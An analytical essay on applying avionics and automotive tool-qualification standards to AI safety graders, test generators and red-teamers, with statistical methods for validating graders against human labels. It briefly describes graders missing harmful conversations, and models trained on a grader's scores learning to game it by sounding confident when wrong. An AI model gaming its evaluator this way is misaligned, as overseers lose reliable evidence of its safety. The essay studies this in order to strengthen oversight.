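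The company then agreed to additional measures, most of which took little effort, such as having someone inspect a log file to confirm that the compiler had run with the right options. With these measures, 10 of the 11 tools dropped to TCL1 and one remained at TCL2. The analysis also showed which functions of the TCL2 tool needed qualification, so the company could ask the tool's vendor for a suitable qualification kit.

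The analysis took between half a day and five days per tool, with an average of two. A quick classification based on default ratings from the literature took an hour and gave confidence levels for 25 of the 37 tools. Under that classification, 12 of the 25 needed qualification, which would take 120 days at ten days each. Analysing the 25 tools properly and qualifying one would take 60 days.

The saving is probably real, but the comparison slightly favours the method. It leaves out the 12 tools that the quick method could not classify, and analysing all 37 would bring the total to 84 days. It also leaves out the effort of doing the extra checks on every future project. On the other hand, the authors mention that ten days is a low estimate for qualifying a tool without a ready-made kit. Most of the authors work for Validas, which developed the analysis software.

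The study is better evidence about cost than about safety. None of the ten tools changed. Their levels dropped because the authors and the developers judged that the added measures would very probably catch or prevent the listed errors. The paper doesn't report any test of this, such as planting errors and counting how many the checks caught. Still, the exercise made the company write down what it was relying on to catch each error.

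### Four ways to qualify a tool

For a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four qualification methods:

- **Increased confidence from use** relies on the tool's record in past projects. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a presentation by a German testing body, lists the conditions. The tool must have served the same purpose in a comparable environment, its specification must not have changed, and the company needs enough data and a systematic record of known errors.
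- **Evaluation of the tool development process** means that someone assesses how the vendor develops the tool, using a suitable national or international standard.
- **Validation of the software tool** means testing it against its specified requirements, analysing any errors that turn up, and examining how it reacts to abnormal conditions.
- **Development in accordance with a safety standard** means that the vendor built the tool to something like ISO 26262 or DO-178. No safety standard fully fits tools, so the vendor selects the relevant requirements.

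The standard grades each method by TCL and ASIL, where "++" means highly recommended and "+" recommended. TÜV SÜD gives the tables of the 2011 edition, which reduce to this:

| Method | TCL3, ASIL A and B | TCL3, ASIL C and D | TCL2, ASIL A to C | TCL2, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Evaluation of the development process | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | ++ | + | ++ |
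| Development to a safety standard | + | ++ | + | ++ |

Siemens reports one change in the current edition, from 2018, which no longer highly recommends development to a safety standard for TCL2 tools.

According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a company should prefer the more highly recommended methods in the table, but it may combine methods, use just one, or use one that isn't listed, as long as it justifies its choice. A company could therefore qualify an ASIL D tool on its past record alone, but it would have to explain why it didn't use validation.

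Each method has practical problems. TÜV SÜD notes that confidence from use is limited because tools often change and use cases differ. Evaluating the vendor's process requires an audit, and new versions require another. Siemens chose validation for its own tools, arguing that an audited process doesn't guarantee that people followed it. But validation requires tests that match the user's use cases.

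Bagnara says these tests must be run in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration the project uses, because the C standard leaves 112 choices to the compiler, such as the size of certain numbers. C is therefore really a large family of languages, and a checker has to assume the same choices as the compiler. If someone changes a single compiler option without updating the checker, the checker may analyse a different program from the one that goes into the car.

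Opinions differ on how much testing is enough. Bagnara thinks a thorough validation needs thousands of tests for a checker of MISRA C, a widely used set of C coding rules, and tens of thousands for a compiler. By that standard, the 190 files that the avionics company prepared for its coding-rule checker would be far too few. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a lighter approach to qualifying a verification tool. The paper uses a set of test cases and argues that a subset is sufficient because the aim is to show that the tool is accurate, not to cover every case.

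Many vendors offer certificates for their tools. exida's *What ASIL is a Software Tool* describes one that confirms a tool as suitable for all ASILs at TCL2, based on past use, process evaluation and validation. Bagnara calls talk of "certified tools" a "marketing hoax", because only the user can qualify a tool, in the context where it will run. He still recommends vendors' qualification kits, which he says can reduce the work by a factor of ten to a hundred. TÜV SÜD, which issues certificates, says that they cover only the certified versions, and that the user must follow the manual and separately classify any use it doesn't list. Both agree that a certificate leaves work for the user, and they disagree mostly about how vendors advertise.

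### IEC 61508 and the next edition

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, but handles tools differently. IEC 61508 sorts tools by what they produce. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that contributes to the running program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss errors but can't create them. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, generates output that contributes to the program.

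Slotosch and colleagues object that this classification considers each tool in isolation and requires users to qualify a T3 tool however well they check its output. A reader's comment on Iskande's post in the blog *ISO 26262 Essentials* says that the people preparing the third edition of IEC 61508 are trying to make output checking a more explicit alternative to qualification. If the comment is right, the general standard will move closer to the automotive one.

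ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. In March 2026 ISO still listed part 8 as a second working draft. ISO's catalogue entry for the new edition shows that a twelve-week ballot on the Draft International Standard opened on 14 October 2026, and that the edition's scope still includes confidence in software tools. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027, with updates on artificial intelligence. The 2018 edition remains current until the new one is published.

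## Whether graders, test generators and red-teamers count as tools to be qualified

No law makes a chatbot developer follow DO-330 or ISO 26262, so the case for qualifying AI evaluators has to come from the reasoning behind the standards. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Developers accept an evaluator's output as safety evidence without checking it.
2. An error in that output could hide a dangerous failure in the model under test.
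3. Qualifying a tool gives its user good grounds for trusting what it reports.
4. Therefore, developers should qualify their evaluators.

The argument also assumes that nobody should rest a safety claim on evidence they have no good grounds to trust, which is hard to dispute. But its conclusion is too strong, because a developer can also get those grounds by checking the output, and both standards accept that. The argument can show at most that developers must either check an evaluator's output or qualify the evaluator.

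### Whether anyone checks the output

How much a developer can check depends on what the evaluator reports. When a red-teamer finds an attack that works, the result is easy to check, because a person can read the transcript and send the same prompts to the model again. But if the red-teamer makes 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, the developer has all of those transcripts to read, and reading them won't show whether a better attacker would have succeeded.

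Test generators have the same problem. Someone who spent 20 seconds on each of 5,000 generated prompts could read them all in about 28 hours and throw out the useless ones. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example of a fault that an engineer would catch by reading a generated test but miss by only counting passed tests. A language model writes a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test should compare the function's answer with the correct temperature, but it gets its "correct" answer by calling the same function, so it can never fail.

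Missing prompts are harder to notice. The developer can compare the prompts with a human-written list, for example by requiring at least 50 prompts for each of the 40 clauses in its policy. That would expose a neglected clause, but not a danger that the policy doesn't cover.

A grader's important errors are among the thousands of transcripts it passed, which people have the least reason to open. So the premise that no one verifies the tool's output is true when the developer's claim rests on what the evaluator did not find, and mostly false when the claim rests on what it found.

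### Whether an error could hide something dangerous

This depends on which failures the evaluator misses. Suppose again that the grader passed 20 harmful conversations out of 10,000. If those 20 are a random mixture, few developers would change a release decision. But if all 20 give dangerous advice on drug doses to people writing in Portuguese, the developer has overlooked an entire type of failure, even though the overall rate is the same.

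Some scores also matter less than others, since missing an instance of flattery is less serious than missing an instance of fraud. A developer could reasonably apply the argument only to the scores that support a safety claim.

Other tests or monitoring after release may also catch what a grader missed. They help less if they rely on AI evaluators too, since those evaluators may make the same mistakes.

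### Whether qualification would justify trust

This seems to be the weakest premise. In the avionics example, the coding-rule checker passed 190 tests, and the company could then trust it on new files, apart from the macros. Engineers had written down exactly what each rule meant, the checker applied the same logic to every file, and version 9.2 would stay the same until the company replaced it. A grader's user can't write down everything that "harmful" covers. The grader may also label the same transcript differently on two runs, and if it is a hosted model, its maker may change it.

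Other AI systems have these problems too. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems. It lists the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift over time among the problems with verifying AI systems. India has adopted the report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

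Testing a grader still provides evidence, but of a different kind. If the grader labels 190 transcripts correctly, the developer can estimate how often it will be wrong on similar transcripts, but can't conclude that it follows a rule.

The grader only has to give as much confidence as the people it replaces, who would get tired and disagree with each other when reading 10,000 transcripts. An avionics authority infers equal confidence from the fact that a tool checks the same things the reviewers did. The grader's user can't infer this and would have to measure how the grader and human readers perform on the same transcripts.

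A developer who can't show this can't claim the credit by using the grader unqualified, and has to check the grader's output or make a weaker claim.

### Classifying evaluators by the credit claimed

A grader that only labels transcripts is a criterion 3 tool under DO-178C, because it replaces people reading the same transcripts and the developer claims no other credit for its output.

The grader becomes a criterion 2 tool if the developer uses its results to justify skipping other tests. Suppose the developer cancels a planned two-week test of the model's medical advice by doctors because the grader found few harmful answers in ordinary conversations. The doctors would have asked about rare drug interactions and unusual patients, which seldom come up in ordinary conversations, so the grader's labels are weak evidence of what the doctors would have found.

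A grader whose scores train the model is closer to criterion 1. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, the grader scores each answer, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the grader scores confident wrong answers higher than honest admissions of ignorance, the model learns to sound confident when it is wrong. A grader used this way can therefore add errors to the product, which a test tool can't do. It doesn't fit criterion 1 perfectly, because its scores never become part of the model the way the instructions a compiler generates become part of the program.

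A developer could avoid qualifying a training grader, as it could a compiler, by thoroughly testing the finished model. But if it uses the same grader for those tests, they can miss errors, because the model has learned to produce answers that this grader scores highly, including some wrong ones.

AI test generators and red-teamers are hard to classify because it is unclear what work they replace. An AI red-teamer that does the same work as a human red team meets criterion 3. But biologists probing a model for help with weapons will probably try attacks that an AI red-teamer doesn't, so a developer who stops using biologists because the AI found nothing is eliminating a different verification process from the one the AI automates. Criterion 2 therefore seems the safer classification until someone shows that AI and human red-teamers find the same kinds of attack.

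On the automotive side, any evaluator whose output counts as safety evidence is TI2, because it could hide an error. The TD rating depends on what else in the workflow would catch its mistakes. Applying both sets of definitions gives this:

| Use of the evaluator | DO-178C criterion | TQL at DAL A | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader sorts transcripts, and people then read all of them | None | None | TI1, TCL1 |
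| Grader labels transcripts, and nobody reads the ones it passes | 3 | TQL-5 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 |
| As above, with a second grader from another maker and people settling disagreements | 3 | TQL-5 | TI2, TD2, TCL2 |
| Grader's low score justifies skipping other tests | 2 | TQL-4 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 |
| Grader's scores train the model, and nobody tests the model by other means | Closest to 1 | TQL-1 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 |
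| Test generator's prompts replace prompts written by people | 3 | TQL-5 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 |
| Red-teamer finds attacks, staff reproduce them, and the developer claims nothing else | None | None | TI1, TCL1 |
| Red-teamer finds nothing, and the developer claims that the model resists attack | 3 | TQL-5 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 |

The TD ratings are debatable, as they are for ordinary tools. TD2 for a second grader is generous if the two graders have similar training, because they may miss the same things.

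The same grader could fall into several of these rows during one project. Early on, engineers use it to sort transcripts and then read them all, so it needs no qualification. Before release they stop reading the transcripts it passes, which makes it a criterion 3 tool and puts it at TCL3. If they then add a second grader and have people settle the disagreements, the first grader drops to TCL2 but remains a criterion 3 tool, because nobody fully verifies its output.

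Then a manager cancels the doctors' review to save two weeks, citing the low scores. In avionics terms, this moves the grader from criterion 3 to criterion 2, and at DAL A from TQL-5 to TQL-4, even though the grader itself hasn't changed. If the developer had counted on the doctors to catch some of the grader's misses, the TCL may go back up as well.

The credit claimed also affects what qualification the programs that support an evaluator need. In OpenAI's simulation of how GPT-6 Astra would behave on coding tasks, one model simulated the tools and GPT-5.6 Sol tested whether the simulated sessions looked real. If OpenAI were bound by DO-330 and claimed credit only for the simulated tests, the simulator would need TQL-5, and Sol would need no qualification. If OpenAI also used the results to skip other tests of software at DAL A, the simulator would need TQL-4, and Sol would need TQL-5 unless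 someone checked its verdicts.

### Language models have no design assurance level

The avionics table can't give a TQL without a DAL, and a general-purpose language model doesn't have one. But DO-330 leaves each industry to set its own criteria, so another industry can replace the DAL with something else. Criterion 3 tools also need TQL-5 at every DAL, so a developer can work out what a grader that only labels transcripts would need without first deciding how dangerous the model is.

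The objection is stronger when the grader's scores are used to train the model. The requirement then ranges from TQL-4 to TQL-1, and someone would have to decide which level applies, perhaps based on the consequences of a wrong safety claim. A grader that checks for rude jokes and a grader that checks for help with weapons could be the same model with different instructions, but nobody would want to treat them alike.

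It isn't clear who would write such criteria. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on a related question, the qualifications and independence of the outside evaluators who assess the most capable general-purpose models. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop report. A well-qualified, independent evaluator could still use a bad grader.

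### A measuring instrument or a compiler

Another objection is that a grader is more like a thermometer than a compiler. The definition of a programming language determines whether a compiler's output is correct, apart from the choices the definition leaves open, but "harmful" has no such definition. Even with a forty-page policy, a company's own staff will disagree about some answers. A laboratory checks a thermometer by comparing it with a reference at several temperatures, recording the error, and repeating this periodically, rather than by proving that it follows its specification.

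This is a good description of a grader, and it affects what evidence the developer needs. A tool's operational requirements have to be verifiable, and "the grader shall flag harmful answers" isn't. The developer could replace it with a testable requirement, such as that the grader agree with the majority of three trained readers on at least 95% of a set of 2,000 transcripts. In DO-330's terms, this moves most of the difficulty from verification to validation, because the developer then has to show that the readers' majority is a good guide to what is harmful and that the 2,000 transcripts resemble the ones the grader will see.

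The reasoning behind tool qualification could still apply to graders despite this objection. An avionics team qualifies its simulator by comparing it with the real flight computer, much as a laboratory calibrates a thermometer.

A grader is harder to validate than a thermometer for two reasons. First, its reference is human opinion, and people disagree about harm much more than laboratories disagree about the temperature of melting ice. Second, a developer may have trained the model under test on scores from a similar grader, so the model may have adapted to the grader in a way that water doesn't adapt to a thermometer.

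### What regulators and standards bodies have said

The clearest official statement comes from EASA, which has extended the avionics principle to AI tools. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of the heads of Asia-Pacific civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for a "domain-specific, risk-based filter" to decide whether AI-based tools used by approved aviation organisations need qualification. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

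This is close to the argument above, but it includes the option of checking the output. The word "fully" suggests that reading a sample of a grader's labels would not be enough for an exemption. EASA also warns in the paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not sufficient by itself. But the paper is a contribution to a discussion, and EASA doesn't suggest that other countries copy its model unchanged. The paper also concerns aviation, so a grader that checks an AI co-pilot would probably fall under the principle if an aircraft maker relied on its labels, but one that checks a chatbot would not.

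EASA has not yet turned this into a rule. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. On 3 June 2026 it published the proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, open to comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no person present. Issue 02 covers only machine learning, and EASA says there that it is not definitive guidance. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the concept paper and the rulemaking, so the rules on tools may come separately. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving toward requirements specific to each domain of aviation.

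A joint group of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE is preparing an aviation standard for AI, ED-324/ARP6983. EASA expects to draw on the group's work when it decides how applicants can comply. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical uses of Linux, gives the end of 2026 as the standard's planned publication date.

Outside aviation, ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the most general document. It covers AI used to develop safety-related systems as well as AI inside them. It sorts uses of AI into levels and the technology into three classes. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI used only during development, for example as an offline support tool. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. According to the report, deep learning models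 will probably be in Class II or III.

The report's example table lists no known adequate methods for Class III technology, whether the AI controls the machine or is only a tool engineers use to build it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a grader belongs in Class II or Class III, which probably depends on whether comparison with human labels counts as an adequate additional method. However, a technical report doesn't impose requirements, and this one deals with physical harm and damage to property or the environment, so much of what a chatbot grader looks for is outside its scope.

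ISO and IEC are following TR 5469 with a technical specification, TS 22440. One part will contain requirements, and the others will contain guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* shows that the committee registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers AI that people use to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. The scope of TR 5469 mentions only design and development, so the addition of "verify" matters for graders, which do verification. ELISA's slides point to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which may be the most relevant text for AI evaluators. The slides describe the specification as a draft, so its contents can still change before publication.

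Car makers already have ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a publicly available specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. Such specifications are quicker to publish and less settled than full standards. This one includes a way of classifying AI errors by their effect on safety. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* suggests using the properties that ISO/PAS 8800 expects of data, such as completeness and representativeness, as a list of potential errors when analysing tools. For a test generator, "not representative" would then be an error that the developer has to find a measure against. This is the reading of one vendor that sells tool qualification, but it fits the method of listing potential errors that car makers already use.

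### Engineers who doubt that it can be done

Seres accepts that a language model needs qualification if nobody checks its output, but he writes that DO-330's tool qualification levels are "currently not feasible for LLMs". He therefore concludes that people have to check the output, and he tells engineers to record which material came from an AI system and whether a person has reviewed it.

His slides date from September 2025, and language models have become much more capable since then. He also works for Astra Labs, which sells software for the kind of tracking and review he recommends. He gives no detailed argument for the claim, but he lists some difficulties. He says models can behave inconsistently in unusual cases, can have hidden intentions, and remain black boxes apart from partial explanations of individual outputs. He advises using separate models, each trained and verified for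 a specific task, which seems like the beginning of a qualification.

*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a chapter of NASA's software handbook, recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case for it. NASA says there is no provable way to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles, so people must keep overseeing and independently verifying it. But it encourages its assurance staff to use AI tools to find defects, as long as they validate how people use the tools and what the tools report.

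Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, are more optimistic about language models as engineering tools. They conclude that the models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of risk without safeguards, and they warn against rejecting them without good reason. They classify each use by the model's autonomy, its impact, and how observable the resulting work is. Impact and observability are close to ISO 26262's tool impact and error detection, which suggests that the automotive scheme can handle language models without much change.

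Whether qualification is feasible probably depends on the level required. TQL-4 and above require records from the tool's maker. That is a serious obstacle for a grader that trains a model or justifies skipping other tests, because nobody wrote a language model's weights from requirements. A grader that only labels transcripts would need just TQL-5, which the user can reach without the maker's help. The main obstacle there is writing testable requirements for the grader.

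## Validating a grader against human labels

The practical way to make a grader's requirements testable is to run the grader on a reference set of transcripts that people have already labelled and compare its labels with theirs.

The requirement suggested earlier, 95% agreement with the majority of three trained readers, is a poor one. If about 1% of the transcripts are harmful, a grader that labels every transcript "acceptable" will agree with the readers about 99% of the time and pass.

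### Operational requirements for the example grader

For the developer with 10,000 conversations, a better set of requirements might look like this:

1. The grader reads one complete conversation together with version 14 of the harmful-content policy. It returns "harmful", "acceptable" or "unclear", and the number of the policy clause it applied.
2. It accepts text conversations of up to 40 turns in English, Spanish or Portuguese, and returns "unclear" for anything else.
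3. It flags at least 85% of harmful conversations, which the developer tests on at least 200 that people have labelled harmful. Among those that people rated severe, it flags at least 95%.
4. It passes at least 99.9% of acceptable conversations.
5. It returns "unclear" for no more than 2% of conversations, and staff read all of these.
6. If it returns no valid label for a conversation, that conversation counts as unclear, never as acceptable.
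7. All of this applies to one model version, one prompt and one group of settings, which the developer records.

The fifth requirement has a limit because a grader could otherwise look accurate by returning "unclear" for every difficult case. The sixth resembles the rule that the coding-rule checker must report any file it can't read. Missing labels are common enough to matter. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity norms, used two graders on 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 returned a valid label for 99.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 for 95.5%, which left 979 responses without a valid label from Claude. A program that counted those as passes would have hidden any failures among them.

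*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which compares eight graders on four datasets, also treats accuracy as only one part of a grader's reliability. The other three parts are whether irrelevant features such as the length or order of answers affect the labels, whether several graders make independent errors, and whether the records show what happened when a grader's output was unusable. A separate problem is how much the labels change when the same grader reads the same transcript twice.

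### Agreement when failures are rare

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%, and 117 of the 10,000 conversations are really harmful. It flags 70 of the 117 and 10 acceptable conversations, which gives the 80 flags. It disagrees with careful human readers about 57 conversations, so the raw agreement is 99.4%. A grader that never flags anything would score 98.8%. Raw agreement therefore differs by less than a percentage point between a grader that finds most of the failures and one that finds none.

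Chance-corrected agreement is a partial remedy. The usual version, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two labellers would reach if each kept their own overall rate of flagging but handed out the flags at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement in the example is 98.05%, so kappa is about 0.71 for the real grader and 0 for the one that never flags anything. But kappa depends on the proportion of harmful transcripts in the reference set. On a set with 100 harmful and 100 acceptable transcripts, the same grader would have a kappa of about 0.60. A developer who compares the two kappas might wrongly conclude that the grader had changed.

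Kappa also doesn't show which kind of mistake the grader makes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a grader marking GPT-4o's answers to legal questions agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. Of all the answers, 10.8% were rejected by the grader but accepted by people, and only 0.9% were accepted by the grader but rejected by people. The grader's sensitivity to wrong answers was 97%, and its specificity was 85%. Its marks would put GPT-4o at 62% correct, while the human raters put it at 72%. If the two error rates were swapped, raw agreement would still be 88.3%, but the grader would miss 39% of the wrong answers.

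Safety claims therefore need sensitivity and specificity as separate numbers.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The share of conversations that a grader flags has two sources, real failures it catches and acceptable conversations it flags by mistake. Writing this as an equation and solving for the real failures gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

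Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, counting a correct answer as the positive case. The formula is the same if a failure is the positive case.

In the example, the estimated failure rate is (0.008 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.999 − 1), or about 1.2%, while the developer claimed a rate below 1%. With 80 flags and this specificity, the estimate falls below 1% only if the grader's sensitivity is above 70%.

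The 60% sensitivity is an estimate from the reference set, though. If the set contained 30 harmful conversations and the grader flagged 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 42% to 75%. Putting those values into the formula gives a true rate between about 0.9% and 1.7%.

This range still leaves out the sampling error in the 80 flags and the uncertainty about specificity. The method that Lee and colleagues recommend accounts for all three sources of uncertainty. If specificity was estimated from three false flags among 3,000 acceptable conversations, their interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.7%. The evidence is therefore far too weak to support the developer's claim, though it doesn't show that the claim is false.

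Small errors in the specificity estimate have a large effect because nearly all the conversations are acceptable. If the specificity were 99.5% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate would be 0.5%. At 99.2%, all 80 flags could be false alarms. To show by testing alone that specificity is at least 99.9%, the grader would have to process about 3,000 acceptable conversations without a single false flag, and reading them would take 250 hours at five minutes each. Staff can instead read the 80 flagged conversations in less than seven hours. If they confirm 70, the developer can divide 70 by the sensitivity to estimate the total number of unacceptable conversations, without knowing the specificity.

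Lee and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with an imperfect grader, 1,000 test items and 200 human-labelled ones. They repeated it 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. The usual confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out. The interval from their method contained it about 95% of the time. They then tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the intervals for six models contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Many published scores would look much less precise with intervals calculated this way.

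### How many labels a developer needs

Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's flagged rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The developer has people label a random sample of the conversations, measures the average difference between their labels and the grader's, and adds this difference to the grader's flagged rate for all 10,000. Suppose the grader flagged 0.8% of all the conversations, including 8 of 1,000 in the sample, and people found 12 harmful ones in that sample. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 1.2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size and gives a formula for its variance.

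The table applies these variance formulas to the example grader, with its sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 99.9%. The margins are approximate.

| How the developer uses human labels | Transcripts people label | 95% margin around 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Random conversations, ignoring the grader | 1,000 | ±0.67 points |
| Random conversations and the correction formula | 1,000 | ±0.70 points |
| Random conversations and prediction-powered inference | 1,000 | ±0.50 points |
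| 200 harmful and 800 acceptable conversations, and the correction formula | 1,000 | ±0.48 points |
| 200 harmful conversations and the grader's 80 flags | 280 | ±0.30 points |

A thousand random conversations contain only about 12 harmful ones, so the developer learns almost nothing about the grader's sensitivity from reading most of them. When the labeled conversations are chosen at random, the correction formula does no better than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven graders they tried beat human-only evaluation with the same number of labels. Stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer, and on an easier benchmark even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

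The method in the last row takes the least staff time and gives the most precise estimate, because people read only the transcripts the grader flags. With a better grader and a larger sample, the developer could use it to support its original claim. Suppose the developer improves the grader until it flags 170 of 200 harmful reference conversations, a sensitivity of 85%. It then runs 20,000 conversations instead of 10,000. The grader flags 160, and staff confirm 140 of them after about 13 hours of reading. The corrected rate is 0.82%, with an interval from about 0.7% to just under 1%. This would support the claim, as long as the 200 reference conversations resemble the new model's failures.

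Finding 200 harmful conversations takes the most work. If 1.2% of conversations are harmful, people would have to read about 17,000 random ones to find that many. The developer will more likely take harmful conversations from older models, red-teaming or user complaints, or write them by hand.

Developers who label a few hundred transcripts, look at the result, and label more where it seems doubtful are letting earlier results affect which items they label next. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes this doesn't happen, although newer versions of the method relax the assumption. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate in advance how many human labels a given precision requires. According to that paper, model ratings may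 replace human ones where mistakes matter little, but expert ratings remain the standard for safety assessment.

### Comparing the grader with its human competitors

A sensitivity of 85% doesn't show whether the grader is as good as the people it replaces, who might catch 95% of harmful conversations or only 70%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to compare a grader directly with human annotators.

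The alternative annotator test needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside one person and checks whether the model's labels or that person's are closer to those of the remaining people. The researcher repeats this for each person and runs a statistical test each time. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people. The test subtracts an allowance from each person's score to reflect the cost of human labour, which makes it easier for the model to pass. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers.

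Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets, from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some way of prompting it. Results varied within datasets. On the skin lesions, the models judged colour well but shape badly. On a dataset of emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity to the user but failed on four of the other nine qualities.

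Newer models probably agree with human labels more often than older ones. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.8% of 997 responses (kappa 0.86), and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 91.5% of the 973 responses it labeled (kappa 0.87). But uneven agreement across kinds of harm is a reason to validate a safety grader separately for each kind. A developer whose policy has 40 clauses would need 1,200 harmful examples to have even 30 per clause.

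The alternative annotator test has two weaknesses as a qualification test for safety. First, the allowance largely determines the result. Calderon and colleagues report that nearly every model passes with an allowance above 0.3 and fails with one below 0.05. Second, the allowance is largest for experts, so a model can pass while doing noticeably worse than the experts it would replace. A large allowance may be sensible for a researcher with a small budget, but a qualification authority applying DO-178C's principle of equal confidence should set it to zero.

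The test's other weakness is more serious here. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gives the most common label can pass if the labels are very uneven. In one of their datasets, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and a model that always gave that score would have passed. On 100 random chatbot conversations, of which perhaps one is harmful, a grader that labels every conversation harmless would tie with the human readers almost every time. They suggest giving rare labels more weight, but then the result would depend on that single harmful conversation. The developer would do better to run the test on a reference set with many harmful items.

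Good results on general tasks also don't guarantee good results on specialist ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal body. None of the models passed the written part, and an LLM judge's marks often differed from the official examiners' marks. Karp and colleagues remark that law needs answers that are always correct, whereas LLM judges are at best correct on average. Results on a reference set are also averages, so the example requirements set a separate minimum for severe cases.

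### When the human readers disagree

Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. This simplifies the mathematics, but people disagree on the difficult transcripts. In *SciIntBench*, agreement was lowest for prompts whose purpose was hidden, both among the human annotators and between the annotators and the graders. So the human labels are least reliable on the prompts where the grader most needs checking.

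A few wrong human labels can distort the results when failures are rare. Suppose the readers correctly label all 117 harmful conversations among the 10,000, but also call 0.5% of the acceptable ones harmful. This adds 49 false failures. If the grader correctly passes all 49, it appears to have missed them, and its measured sensitivity drops from 60% to about 42%. A developer could spend weeks trying to fix misses that are actually labeling errors. Having a second person check every item on which the grader and the first reader disagree would help, although it would not catch mistakes they both made.

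Taking the majority label of three readers can give the wrong answer on safety questions. Calderon and colleagues point out that in labelling hate speech, often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises that something is offensive. Similarly, a pharmacist might notice a dangerous drug combination that the other two readers missed. The majority label would then be "acceptable", and a grader that agreed with the pharmacist would be scored as wrong. It seems better to have a specialist decide every item on which the readers split, and to report the grader's sensitivity separately for those items.

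A developer with too few people to label transcripts might use a panel of AI models as the reference instead. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested panels of 5 to 17 models on five benchmarks and found that the majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. They also developed a score that uses the panel's behaviour, without any human labels, to predict which verdicts are unreliable. Among the half of the items that this score ranked as safest, the panels were still wrong on 6% to 24%. Such a score could help decide which transcripts people should read, but it can't replace the people who label the reference set, partly because models may share the same mistakes.

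### When the reference set differs from real traffic

A reference set with 200 harmful and 200 acceptable conversations has a very different mix from real traffic, where about 1% are harmful. Prediction-powered inference would give badly wrong estimates from this set unless the developer weighted the items back to their real proportions. Without weighting, people would label half the conversations harmful and the example grader would flag 30%, so the method would add the 20-point difference to the grader's flagged rate on real traffic and estimate that about 21% of all conversations were harmful.

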